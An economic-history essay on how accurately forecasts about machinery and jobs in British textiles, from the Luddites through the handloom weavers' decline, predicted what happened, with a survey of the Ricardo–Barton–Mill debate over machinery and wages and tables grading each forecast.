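The Yorkshire woollen trade relied on thousands of small master clothiers. A clothier bought wool, made it into cloth at home with his family and a few journeymen, and sold it in one of the public cloth halls. For the heavier processes he took his materials to a local mill that worked for hire, so he was already using machines. His worry was that merchants would set up factories of their own.

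The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) records the clothiers' fear that factories would "gradually root out" the domestic system and turn independent masters into wage-earners. The clothiers wanted Parliament to enforce two sixteenth-century laws, one limiting the number of looms under one roof and the other requiring apprenticeships. The committee warmly praised the domestic system but declared these fears "at present at least, wholly without foundation".

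The committee had some evidence. The factories around Leeds that had caused the alarm made no more than 8,000 pieces of cloth a year. Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had grown from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, so domestic clothiers must have made nearly all of the increase. The committee also thought that merchants were better off buying in the halls. A merchant who built a factory would tie up capital in buildings and machinery, supervise a large workforce, and risk making cloth that nobody ordered. Several rich merchants said they were not considering it.

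The weakness in this argument is that its evidence dates from when factories were new. A share of under 3 percent shows that factories had not yet taken over, but the clothiers hadn't claimed that they had. The merchants' reasons were sound in 1806, when most weaving was still done by hand and a factory gained little by gathering weavers in one building. Small clothiers were still numerous in Yorkshire in the 1830s, but by the end of the century factories made nearly all of the county's cloth, because power looms and other machines had made factory production much cheaper. The committee added that even if merchants had been turning to factories, the law shouldn't necessarily stop them. Its forecast therefore offered the clothiers some comfort but was hardly the reason for its policy.

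Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising the nap with teasels and cutting it level with heavy hand shears, and they were among the best-paid men in the trade. Two machines could do their job. The gig mill raised the nap on a revolving cylinder, and the shearing frame worked the shears by power. A law from the reign of Edward VI had banned gig mills, but nobody was sure whether it covered the new ones. After riots in Wiltshire in about 1802, the question went to Parliament. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that the committee chiefly considered whether the machines did good work, with little attention to the croppers' livelihoods, and that Parliament allowed the machines.

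The Yorkshire croppers' fears came true quickly. Figures they gave in 1817 show 72 gig mills in the county, up from 5 in 1806, and 1,462 machine-driven shears, up from 100. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. The men who collected these figures wanted help from Parliament, so they may have overstated them, but the trade did disappear within a generation.

### What the Luddites were complaining about

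Luddism, the campaign of machine-breaking that ran from 1811 to 1816, involved several trades with different grievances. It began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made hosiery on hand-worked frames. In early 1812 it spread to the Yorkshire croppers, who attacked shearing frames, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked some of the first power looms. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

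The croppers were fighting a new machine. One threatening letter from the Yorkshire Luddites demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", which suggests that they did not object to other machines. The framework knitters used the stocking frame, which was already more than two hundred years old. They objected to falling piece rates, to employers who took on workers without an apprenticeship, and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that hosiers made by cutting up wide pieces of knitted cloth and sewing them together. They tended to break the frames of employers who did these things and leave other frames alone. In 1812 they also promoted a bill to regulate the trade, which passed the Commons but failed in the Lords.

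The knitters therefore should not be counted as having predicted that machines would take their jobs. The closest their campaign came to a forecast was the claim that bad goods and unrestricted entry would drag the trade down. The knitters did become poorer, but their trade grew from nearly 30,000 frames in 1812 to more than 48,000 in 1844, before steam-driven frames had made much difference.

Other petitions of these years were also about work practices. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, printed a petition from February 1806 in which woollen weavers in Gloucestershire complained that master clothiers were breaking the laws that protected the trade. *The Industrial Revolution* explains that trained weavers wanted employers to hire only men who had served an apprenticeship, particularly when work was scarce. Parliament suspended the apprenticeship rule and later abolished it. Keeping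 the rule might have reduced the competition the petitioners faced for work, but this had little to do with machines.

### Handloom weavers ask for a minimum wage

Handloom weaving was one of the better manual jobs in Britain in the 1790s. Acemoglu and Johnson report the general belief that some weavers earned 40s. for a four-day week in the best years, from about 1780 to 1800. That figure probably applies to good workers in good times, but high rates did draw people into the trade. *The Industrial Revolution* describes farmers having to raise wages to keep their labourers from taking up weaving.

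Weavers' rates began to fall after 1800, and the weavers asked Parliament to set a minimum. A committee unanimously rejected the idea in 1808 because it thought a minimum would be impossible to enforce and would probably make the distress worse. Weavers and other cotton workers from Manchester, Bolton, Paisley and elsewhere tried again in 1811, with proposals that included public money and limits on entry to the trade and on labour-saving methods. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records that the committee blamed the distress on poor sales of cotton goods and called it "temporary". The committee thought the objection to labour-saving machines would have been just as strong against the loom itself when that was new.

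The committee also argued, more perceptively, that rules about who could do which job might "confine workmen to a trade" that could no longer employ them. This was a real danger for weavers, although the committee doesn't seem to have expected it soon.

The weavers next discovered that an Elizabethan law already allowed magistrates to set their wages. In 1812 they asked the magistrates to use it, and Parliament responded by repealing the law. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a petition from Bolton against the repeal, in which the petitioners described almost constant reductions in their pay. By this time they were mostly reporting what had already happened to them and made few predictions.

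In a June 1820 debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker described the cotton trade as "growing less and less every hour". He was badly wrong, as annual imports of raw cotton grew from 26 million lb in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s. He presumably inferred the industry's decline from that of its largest group of workers.

The Select Committee on Emigration (1827), in an extract titled *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, was much more accurate. It reported that the cotton trade had at first grown fast enough to absorb nearly all the weavers whom power looms displaced. Then a slump cut demand just as the machines were increasing output, and other trades were too full to take more people. The committee saw "little hope that any revival of trade" would bring the weavers' work back. It proposed settling about 1,200 families in North America for £75,000,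 which would have helped between six and seven thousand people at a time when there were some 240,000 cotton handloom weavers, not counting their dependants.

### The inquiries of 1834–35 and 1837–41

More than 112,000 people signed or supported the petitions that led to a select committee on the handloom weavers in 1834 and 1835. The committee gave five causes for the weavers' distress: the growth of machinery, heavy taxation from the wars, currency changes that made taxes more burdensome, exports of British yarn to foreign competitors, and competition among employers with low profits. A majority recommended a legal minimum wage, but only fifteen of the committee's sixty-seven members voted for the report.

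Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records the debate that followed in 1835. John Maxwell, who moved for a bill, described a weaver whose weekly earnings had fallen from 26s. or 27s. in 1797 to 5s. 6d. in 1834, though he now worked two hours longer each day. Maxwell told the House that the earlier wage bought 281 pounds of flour and the later one 81. The fall was real, but he had misread the committee's figures. The earlier wage could buy 100 pounds of flour, and 281 pounds was the average of the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat it could buy.

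Opponents of the bill told the weavers to find other work. Maxwell asked where they could find it, since farming already had too many labourers and trade unions elsewhere were keeping newcomers out to protect their own wages. The radical MP Joseph Hume hoped that most of the weavers would soon move to other occupations, and Edward Baines wanted them to raise their children to do other work.

Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, predicted that a minimum wage would make the weavers' distress ten times worse. John Bowring, a committee member who had voted against its report, explained how this could happen: if handwoven cloth cost more, capital would move to power looms and weavers would lose work sooner. He also thought that unemployed weavers would ignore a legal rate. He had been in Lyon during the silk weavers' rising, and said that people there broke an official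 wage tariff within a week. Bowring chose this example to support his case, but it is at least evidence from a minimum wage that had been tried. Parliament never passed the bill, so neither side's prediction about it can be graded.

Bowring's forecast about the machines was unconditional. The handloom weaver had already lost many kinds of cloth to the power loom, he said, and "will infallibly be compelled to surrender many more". He compared the weavers of Dacca in Bengal, whose export trade had collapsed when cheaper British cotton arrived. Many starved, and most of the others went into farming. Bowring concluded that no wage law could have saved them. (He blamed the power loom alone for this, but machine-spun yarn had also made British cloth cheaper.)

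His forecast about the Corn Laws was less accurate. He said that without these grain tariffs, English handloom weavers would have nothing to fear from foreign competition. But by the time Parliament repealed the tariffs in 1846, British power looms were eliminating handloom weaving, and the price of grain hardly mattered to the trade.

A royal commission that included the economist Nassau Senior investigated the weavers again between 1837 and 1841. The Hand-Loom Weavers Commission's *Extracts from the report of the Commissioners* (1841) brought its conclusions to a wider public. Hansard records a Commons motion in December 1837 to raise weavers' wages by law or cut their taxes. The commission's inquiry led it to the opposite view. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes one commissioner, who wrote that the weaver's best friends were those who would help him "transfer his labour to other channels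 of industry".

In 1840 W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner, believed that young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade. He most pitied the old weavers who had stayed in hope of a recovery. The commission also found that handloom weavers who worked in factories had little to complain of, and that their piece rates in the West of England cloth trade had held up. *The Industrial Revolution* infers that factories absorbed these weavers as power looms came in, while cottage weavers bore the losses.

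The same evidence included a claim that power looms had put comparatively few handlooms completely out of use. Later figures make this very doubtful. The statistician George Wood estimated that the number of cotton handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 123,000 in 1840, 43,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

### Did power looms cause the collapse?

Wood also compiled the standard series of weavers' earnings, in old pence (12 to a shilling, 240 to a pound). Acemoglu and Johnson compare his figures with the usual estimates of the number of power looms.

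| Year | Weekly earnings of a cotton handloom weaver | Cotton handloom weavers | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d. | 184,000 | very few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99d. | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75d. | 240,000 | – |
| 1833 | – | 200,000–250,000 | at least 100,000 |

The timing of the fall in hand weavers' earnings makes it hard to attribute to the power loom. Earnings fell by 165d. between 1806 and 1830, and 141d. of that, or 85 percent, came before 1820. Maxwell said in 1835 that a power loom could produce four times as much as a hand weaver. Early power looms were slower, but even at that rate the 2,400 looms of 1813 would have matched the output of fewer than 10,000 of the 212,000 weavers. The looms of 1820 would have matched the output of about a quarter of the trade.

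Acemoglu and Johnson present the collapse mainly as an effect of automation. Their figures support this much better for the years after 1820. For the earlier years, it makes more sense to start with how easily people could become weavers. A handloom cost little, and women, children and new arrivals from Ireland could soon learn to use one. Many people took up weaving when rates were high, and when rates fell, the weavers already in the trade worked longer to make up their income, which put still more cloth on the market. By the 1830s, people generally believed that weavers worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

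Wartime disruption to trade, and then the return of peace, also hurt the weavers. *The Industrial Revolution* likewise finds that the power loom had no great effect on weavers' employment in the first years of the century. Framework knitters, whose trade was also crowded, sank into poverty too, even though they faced no competition from powered machines at the time.

Overcrowding isn't a complete explanation either. The number of weavers rose by 30 percent between 1806 and 1820 while their average earnings fell by 59 percent, so the total paid to them nearly halved during a great expansion of the cotton industry. Longer hours account for some of the difference, and 1806 may have been an unusually good year. There were also enough power looms by 1820 that they may already have been lowering the price of the plainer cloths.

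The power loom's effect on later years is much clearer. The cotton trade grew enormously after 1820, and without the power loom it would have needed far more hand weavers, whose earnings would very likely have recovered. Instead, factories produced the additional cloth. At Maxwell's rate, the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do the work of 400,000 weavers, more than the trade had ever employed. Power looms probably weren't the main reason weavers were poor in 1820, but they explain why weavers stayed poor and why almost none were left by the 1860s.

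### How spinning misled people about weaving

Experience with the jenny and the water-frame led people in the cotton districts to conclude that machines displace some workers but growing trade soon absorbs them. The Hammonds thought that many economists drew the same conclusion from this example and expected every machine to have the same effect. David Ricardo was among the optimists until he changed his mind in 1821. Rasbotham had reasoned from the flying shuttle to the jenny, and the 1811 committee reasoned from the loom to the machines that came after it, but neither asked why the earlier invention had turned out well.

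Spinning comes before weaving, so machines that made yarn cheap increased the demand for weavers, who still worked by hand and lived in the same districts. Cheaper weaving increased the demand for yarn, but mules already spun most of it and needed few extra workers. Cotton factories did not expand fast enough to take on many weavers until the 1820s. No other nearby trade was booming, and factory jobs paid about 120d. a week in 1806, half of what a handloom weaver then earned. Staying at the loom therefore looked sensible in those years.

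The rule also relied on an incomplete account of spinning. It fitted Lancashire cotton, where displaced spinners could become weavers. In the farming parishes of southern and eastern England, women who spun wool and flax lost their work and had no such industry nearby, but hardly anyone treated their experience as a test of the rule. An observer in 1810 who had asked what became of these women would have had good reason to worry about the weavers.

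The Emigration Committee of 1827 accepted that cotton had absorbed displaced workers before, but it checked whether the conditions still held instead of relying on that precedent, and found that other trades were full. In 1835, Bowring similarly used the ruin of the Dacca weavers as his example instead of the success of Lancashire spinning.

### Scoring the two sides

The thirty-year rule applies to every forecast in the table except the one by the Yorkshire clothiers, who described a gradual change and so made a claim about the long run.

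| Forecast | Judged at | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire spinners, 1780: total loss of employment | 1810 | partly right | wrong | not scorable | partly right |
| Manufacturers, 1780: great expansion of cotton | 1810 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
| Rasbotham, about 1780: jennies will benefit weavers | 1810 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
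| Ogden, 1783: jennies will keep the weft | 1813 | wrong | not scorable | not scorable | wrong |
| Yorkshire clothiers, 1806: factories will gradually root out the domestic system | 1914 | right | right | not scorable | right |
| Woollen committee, 1806: no ground for alarm at present | 1836 | partly right | not scorable | right | partly right |
| Croppers, about 1802–12: finishing machines will take their living | 1832–42 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
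| Committee on the weavers, 1811: distress is temporary | 1841 | wrong | not scorable | wrong | partly right |
| Emigration Committee, 1827: revival of trade will not restore weavers' work | 1857 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
| Hume, 1835: most weavers will soon find other work | 1865 | right | partly right | partly right | not scorable |
| Bowring, 1835: power looms will take many more kinds of cloth | 1865 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |

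Some of these grades were close. The Lancashire spinners were right that the patent machines would destroy hand spinning, but wrong that this would leave the county's cotton workers without work. Their forecast would have been much more accurate for wool spinners in Suffolk. The 1811 committee gets partial credit for its mechanism because poor sales probably did matter more than power looms at that date. Hume does not get full credit because nobody knows how many weavers moved to other jobs and how many kept weaving until they died.

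Of these forecasts, Rasbotham's is the one whose apparent accuracy depends most on the date chosen to judge it. In 1806 his promise looked sound, because weavers still earned twice as much as factory workers. By 1820 they earned less than factory workers, partly because cheap yarn had drawn so many people into weaving. His advice could satisfy a weaver who took it in 1780 for most of his working life, but probably not the weaver's son.

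Several of the correct forecasts could have been made by extending existing trends. Cotton had been growing fast for a decade when the manufacturers predicted that it would expand, and the number of power looms had grown sevenfold between 1820 and 1833, before Bowring predicted that they would take more of the trade. Extending the trend would also have given a more accurate forecast than the 1811 committee's, since weavers' rates had been falling for about ten years. The croppers and the Emigration Committee did better than this method would have, because Yorkshire had only five gig mills in 1806 and the number of handloom weavers had not yet begun to fall in 1827.

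## The economists' argument over machinery and jobs, 1817–1848

Petitioners and MPs mostly argued about one trade at a time, but economists asked whether machinery could reduce the demand for labour in the country as a whole. In the 1810s most of them thought it could not. David Ricardo wrote in 1815 that nobody any longer questioned that better machinery tended to raise real wages. He entered Parliament in 1819, and on 16 December that year, in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard about the mill owner Robert Owen's plan for helping the poor, he said that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Piero Sraffa quotes the speech in the Online Library of Liberty's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. In May 1821 Ricardo published a chapter arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour.

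### Why Ricardo expected no loss of work

Ricardo explained his earlier view in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* with an example about stockings. If a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many, half the workers lose their jobs. The capital that employed them still exists, however, and its owner wants a profit, so he will use it to hire people to make something else. He will find buyers because, as Adam Smith had said, people's appetite for food is limited but their desire for furniture, clothes and ornaments is not. Money wages stay the same, prices fall, and labourers end up better off, apart from the inconvenience of changing jobs.

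This is a pure compensation argument. It assumes that money once spent on wages will still be spent on wages after the employer buys a machine.

### Barton's steam engine

John Barton, a young Quaker of independent means, distinguished between fixed and circulating capital in *Observations on the circumstances which influence the condition of the labouring classes* (1817). Fixed capital includes machines and buildings, while circulating capital is what an employer spends on wages and materials and recovers when the goods are sold. Barton thought that only growth in circulating capital created lasting demand for labour. In a comparison of British and Indian muslin that Marx reproduces in *Theories of Surplus Value*, he guessed that the British cloth took at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar Indian piece, and no more than a hundredth of the circulating capital. In principle,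 a country could put a whole year's savings into machines and need no more workers than before.

Barton had already made the argument to Ricardo in a letter. If a manufacturer spends £1,000 on hiring workmen, he wrote, they produce £1,100 worth of cloth, and the manufacturer makes 10 percent. If he spends it on a steam engine, he makes the same profit, but the supply of cloth grows by only £100 worth a year.

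In his reply of 20 May 1817, Ricardo conceded that capital in the form of machinery would give "less permanent employment to labour", but he denied that this made society poorer. The workmen would consume £1,000 worth of goods while making £1,100 worth, so the clear gain was £100 in both cases. He also objected that no machine entirely replaces human labour, since somebody has to regulate a steam engine, fetch its coal and repair it.

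The accounting is correct, but it treats what the workmen consumed as a cost, although they lived on it. Ricardo, who even compared the workmen to "a rapidly perishable machine", had come to treat this as the central issue by 1821.

### The example of 1821

Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his book. It depends on a distinction between gross produce, which is everything that workers make in a year, and net produce, which is the part left for profits and rent after wages. Ricardo had assumed that the two always rise together, but he now thought that net produce could rise while gross produce fell.

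His example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. This man has £20,000 of capital, £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities for his workers. He pays them £13,000 in wages, which they spend on these goods. Over the year they produce new goods worth £15,000. He sets aside £13,000 of this for next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a profit of 10 percent on his whole capital.

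The following year he has half his workers build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, so nobody loses a job yet. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of food and necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit from the food and necessities, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still £20,000, but he has moved £7,500 of it from wages into the machine.

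| | Before the machine | Building the machine | Using the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid during the year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| New machine | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

If wages per worker stay the same, 58 of every 100 workers now have no job. The others, with the machine's help, produce £7,500 worth of goods after the cost of repairs. This is half the previous gross produce, but it is enough to replace the £5,500 spent on wages and give the capitalist the same £2,000 profit.

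Ricardo kept profit constant for simplicity, but a small change to his example shows why an employer would buy such a machine. If the remaining workers made £8,000 worth of goods instead of £7,500, profit would rise by a quarter, to £2,500, though output would still be little more than half its old level. Ricardo concluded that employers will always adopt a machine that increases net produce, whatever it does to gross produce. He therefore held that the labourers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

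The example needs assumptions that Ricardo did not state. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstruct it as a farm with several grades of land, where the machine works only on land better than the worst in use. Landlords then take any additional corn as rent, and the profit rate stays at 10 percent. They find that his second example, in which a clothier buys the machine, needs the much stronger assumption that the machine is only just worth adopting. They also show that total employment would be no lower than before if the landlords received at least £8,250 more in rent and spent it on luxuries made entirely by hand.

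Marx raised a more basic objection to Ricardo's argument. He agreed that gross produce could fall in agriculture, for instance when a landowner replaced crops with sheep, but thought it absurd to extend this to industry. British output of cotton cloth grew enormously while the handloom weavers starved. Marx seems right, which means Ricardo had shown how machinery could hurt workers, but not how it was hurting the weavers, the best-known victims of his time.

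One of his minor examples comes closer. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he can get a larger crop by replacing fifty of them with horses and feeding the horses with the food those men would have eaten. Gross and net produce both rise, but demand for labour falls unless he can afford to keep the men as well.

### Ricardo's qualifications

Ricardo did not want anyone to discourage machinery. He wrote that his example assumed a sudden invention, but that inventions come gradually and employers mostly build machines out of new savings instead of diverting money from wages. In that case the farmer in the example would keep his £13,000 of circulating capital and dismiss nobody, but he would hire fewer additional workers than he otherwise could have. As capital grew, demand for labour would grow too, but more slowly.

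Ricardo also expected saving to make up for any initial loss. Cheaper goods would let capitalists live as well as before on less money, and they would invest the difference and hire more workers. He thought this "must soon create a fund" larger than the one lost. The time needed depends on the size of the gain. In the version of the example with £2,500 of profit, a capitalist who saved the additional £500 every year and earned 10 percent on it would need about ten years to rebuild the £7,500, which is quick for an economy but a third of a working life for the people he dismissed.

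Foreign competition was his other reason for welcoming machines. If Britain held them back, capital would go abroad, where it would employ no British workers. A machine at home would at least need people to make and run it. A country that rejected machinery might also have to export goods that took two days to make in exchange for goods that took one.

Ricardo thought that expensive food raised wages and so encouraged employers to use machinery, and that America, where food was cheap, had much less reason to use it. But by the 1860s Americans were known for mechanizing almost everything. Marx quotes a newspaper report on the London exhibition of 1862 that lists American machines for milking cows, making paper bags and wringing clothes. American labour was expensive despite cheap food because workers were scarce.

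### Why Ricardo changed his mind

There are two main explanations for Ricardo's reversal. Sotiroff, in *Barton, John*, credits Barton. Thomas Robert Malthus cited Barton's pamphlet in a book of 1820, and Sotiroff thinks this reminded Ricardo of his old correspondence with Barton. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt Barton's influence because Ricardo had rejected his argument in 1817. They point to the distress of the handloom weavers, whose earnings had more than halved since 1806. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on the poor laws from 1819, and in August of that year the authorities violently broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, which became known as Peterloo. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress likely influenced Ricardo, but they acknowledge that nobody has found a particular moment when it changed his mind.

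The dates fit Barton's influence on Ricardo better than the influence of the distress that Acemoglu and Johnson describe. In March 1819 Ricardo told the Commons that wages were too low to support the labouring classes, and Hansard's *Mr David Ricardo* shows that he spoke on a bill about the framework knitters in May. He defended machinery in a speech that December, four months after Peterloo. In 1820 he still wrote to a friend that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour". He had therefore seen much of that distress without changing his view.

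Ricardo began to waver in the autumn of 1820, while making notes on Malthus's book. Malthus had quoted Barton on fixed and circulating capital, and Ricardo wrote of that passage that capital turned into machinery creates little additional demand for labour. In another note he asked whether replacing men with horses would help the working classes. According to the Online Library of Liberty introduction, he had apparently not changed his mind by 29 November, but Malthus knew by 12 March 1821 that he had. A third possible influence was a friend named Mallet, who recorded in his diary that Ricardo had told him the new chapter resulted from an objection Mallet had raised at Ricardo's dinner table in about 1820.

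The chapter itself also suggests that Barton influenced Ricardo more than the weavers' distress did. Ricardo cites Barton with approval, and his main example is about a farmer's stock of food, while he mentions a cotton manufacturer only in passing. If he had been reasoning mainly from the weavers, he would hardly have settled on a theory in which output has to fall. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a letter of June 1821 in which he wrote that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work, but the chapter was already in print by then. Although the weavers' distress may well have made him more willing to reconsider, there is better evidence that he did so because of Barton's argument, which reached him again through Malthus.

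### McCulloch and Say on cheaper goods

Ricardo's reversal was awkward for John Ramsay McCulloch, his most loyal follower. In January 1820 McCulloch had sided with Barton in the *Edinburgh Review*, arguing that nobody would build a machine unless it displaced more circulating capital than it cost, so that its first effect was to lower wages. Ricardo talked him out of this, and in March 1821 McCulloch announced in the same journal that "no improvement of machinery can possibly diminish the demand for labour". A few weeks later he received Ricardo's new edition, in which Ricardo had adopted something like the position McCulloch had just abandoned. McCulloch complained of its "extreme erroneousness", and told Ricardo that if the new reasoning was sound, the laws against the Luddites were a disgrace. Ricardo answered that his conclusions were as demonstrable as geometry.

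McCulloch argued that when a machine makes cloth cheaper, people either buy more cloth or spend what they save on something else, and somebody has to make whatever they buy. He also thought wages depended on the ratio of capital to population, so machinery that helped capital grow would raise them.

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say had argued this more cautiously in his *Traité d'économie politique*, first published in 1803. He admitted that a new machine puts some people out of work at first. His favourite example was printing, which ruined the copyists but made books so cheap that the trade came to employ far more people than copying ever had. Say's mechanism works best when a lower price greatly increases demand, as it did for books and cotton. In Ricardo's stocking example, demand only doubles, and the displaced workers have to look for work elsewhere.

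Neither man paid enough attention to who would get the new jobs. Marx pointed out that the food a dismissed worker used to eat stays on the market, but somebody else may eat it or a merchant may export it. Spending on other goods may eventually create as many jobs as the machine destroyed, but those jobs tend to go to younger people entering the labour market. Barton made a similar point about distance in 1833, asking whether ploughmen no longer needed in Sussex were supposed to walk to Manchester and become cotton spinners.

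### Malthus and Sismondi on missing buyers

Malthus did not share Barton's general pessimism. He accepted that an individual employer might spend money on machines at the expense of wages, but thought that across a whole nation fixed capital usually helped circulating capital to grow. He worried about whether anyone would buy the additional goods. He had told Ricardo in October 1817 that if output became more abundant without becoming more valuable, demand would stagnate and new workers would find no jobs. On this view, machinery benefits labour as long as the market grows with output.

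The Genevan economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi took this worry further in *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819). He pointed out that workers are also customers. If people already want more cloth than weavers can make, a new loom is beneficial. If the market is already full, the loom takes away the income of people who would have bought cloth and other things, and manufacturers are left with goods they cannot sell. He thought competition made this worse because manufacturers adopted machines to take customers from one another rather than to meet demand for more cloth.

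In March 1821 Malthus wrote to Sismondi, with whom he was on friendly terms, that Ricardo had changed his mind and would now say that machinery might injure labourers permanently. Malthus added that this was "perhaps a little farther than I should go". The letter appears in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. McCulloch called the ideas of Malthus and Sismondi "poisonous nostrums".

Much of this disagreement was about whether people promptly spend or invest the money that machines save. Say and McCulloch assumed they did, Sismondi thought they often did not, and Malthus was somewhere in between. Ricardo still agreed with Say about this in 1821. In his example, the capitalist spends or invests everything he has, and workers lose their jobs anyway.

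### Mill's answer in 1848

John Stuart Mill returned to the question in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He accepted Ricardo's logic that turning circulating capital into fixed capital would hurt labourers, but he thought this conversion hardly ever happened on a large scale. He argued that countries that built many machines had fast-growing capital, and that investors paid for the machines out of that growth. Mokyr and colleagues quote his conclusion that improvements are seldom if ever injurious, "even temporarily, to the labouring classes in the aggregate".

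Mill took what Ricardo had offered as a qualification and made it the main argument. Because his claim was about the effect "in the aggregate", it could be true of the country even if a whole trade was ruined. He also thought legislators had a duty to look after people whose livelihoods were sacrificed to everybody else's gain.

### How the economists scored

None of these economists said how large the effects would be, so the table gives grades only for the direction of each claim. Each claim has two grades, one after thirty years and one in 1914, because several of the economists expected the short run to differ from the long run. The grades for claims about labourers as a whole are based on the average real wage and total employment. Say's claim is dated from the 1819 edition of his book.

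| Claim | After thirty years | By 1914 | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton, 1817: the demand for labour need not keep pace with wealth | partly right | partly right | partly right |
| Ricardo, 1819: machinery does not lessen the demand for labour | right | right | partly right |
| Sismondi, 1819: machinery that outruns demand impoverishes workers | partly right | wrong | partly right |
| Say, 1819: machinery costs jobs briefly, then creates more | partly right | right | partly right |
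| Malthus, 1820: machinery helps labour if markets grow | right | right | right |
| Ricardo, 1821: machinery often hurts labourers until savings recover | partly right | right | partly right |
| McCulloch, 1821: no machine can reduce the demand for labour or wages | partly right | right | partly right |
| Mill, 1848: machinery seldom hurts labourers as a whole, even temporarily | right | right | right |

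The opinion that Ricardo retracted was a better forecast than the one that replaced it. Average real wages rose by about a third in the thirty years after 1820 and the number of jobs grew, so his 1819 statement holds for the country as a whole, though this doesn't prove that machinery caused the improvement. His 1821 statement describes what happened in particular trades, and would have been a much better guide for a young man deciding whether to take up weaving. McCulloch's words "can possibly" made his claim too strong, since a single ruined trade is enough to refute it.

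The optimists' forecasts were weakest on timing. Say expected the losses to be brief, and Ricardo expected savings to offset them "soon", but hand spinners were losing work from the 1780s to the 1830s, and cotton handloom weaving never recovered. Mokyr and colleagues describe the transition as by and large a matter of one generation, much longer than Say's readers would have expected.

Barton was literally right that employment would not keep pace with wealth, since output grew much faster than the number of workers. But labour's share of national income hardly changed, at least on Crafts's estimates, because pay per worker rose, which Barton gave no reason to expect. Sismondi's forecast was the least accurate over the long run, because unemployment among trade-union members showed no upward trend before 1914, though his mechanism describes a slump fairly well. Malthus's forecast rates as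 fully accurate partly because he made it conditional, and foreign customers did buy ever more British cotton.

The optimists of 1819–21 did better than simple baselines, since predicting either no change or a continuation of the trend would have missed the rise in real wages that followed. Mill had an easier task in 1848 because wages had been growing for some time, and anyone who extended the trend would have agreed with him.

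### New products and new occupations

All these economists wrote as if displaced workers would mainly go into kinds of work that already existed. Ricardo said that capital might move into the production of "a new, or at any rate of a different commodity", but the jobs he listed for displaced people were in manufacturing and domestic service, along with the army and navy in wartime. He was right about service, which became the largest occupation for women in Victorian Britain. Say expected more printers, and McCulloch expected more of whatever people already bought. The pessimists made the same assumption, and it hurt their forecasts more because they were asking whether enough work would be left.

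Machines made existing goods more cheaply, but inventors also created new goods and services, and with them new occupations. Mokyr and colleagues consider this the main thing that economists of the period missed. A theory that measures the demand for labour by the size of a wage fund, or by total spending, can allow for more or fewer jobs, but it can't be used to predict new occupations such as railway signalman.

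Ricardo had some excuse for overlooking new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Johnson find were not central to industrialization until the railways of the 1830s, and not widespread until after about 1850. Mill had less excuse, since roughly 250,000 people were building railways in Britain in 1847, about as many as had woven cotton by hand at that trade's peak. Most of these construction jobs disappeared when the boom ended, and the permanent jobs, in running trains and sending telegrams, became common only later in the century. By then, handloom weavers' children could apply for them, but most of the weavers themselves were too old or had died.

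## Forecasts about factory hours and factory skill, 1832–1853

The people who argued about factory hours put numbers on their forecasts, which none of the economists did for the effects of machinery. They calculated how far a shorter day would cut profits and wages, and Parliament then shortened the day, making this one of the cleaner tests in the machinery debate. A second forecast from the same years, that an automatic spinning machine would let employers do without their skilled spinners, is also specific enough to check within a generation.

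### The inquiries of 1832 and 1833

Children in cotton mills usually worked as long as the adults they assisted, and an Act of 1831 let them work up to twelve hours a day. Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, wanted to lower the limit to ten. Since a mill could hardly run without its children and teenagers, a limit on their hours would in practice have limited everyone's.

Sadler chaired the select committee of 1832 on his own bill and called mainly witnesses whom factory work had harmed. The committee's expectation, inferred from their testimony, was that a ten-hour day would protect children's health and leave them time for school. In response, Robert Hyde Greg, whose family ran Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, and other mill owners lobbied for a royal commission to take more evidence (Toms and Shepherd, 2013, *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution*). Supporters of the bill called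 it "the Masters' commission".

The commission of 1833 agreed that long hours damaged children but did not want to restrict adults. According to Jeans's *Factory Act Legislation*, a prize essay of 1891 that compares the old predictions with the results, the commissioners proposed employing children in two sets, so that one could relieve the other and the mill could run for twelve hours as before. The Factory Act of 1833 followed this approach. It kept children under nine out of most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to eight hours a day with two hours of school, and let teenagers work twelve. It also provided for four inspectors to enforce the rules.

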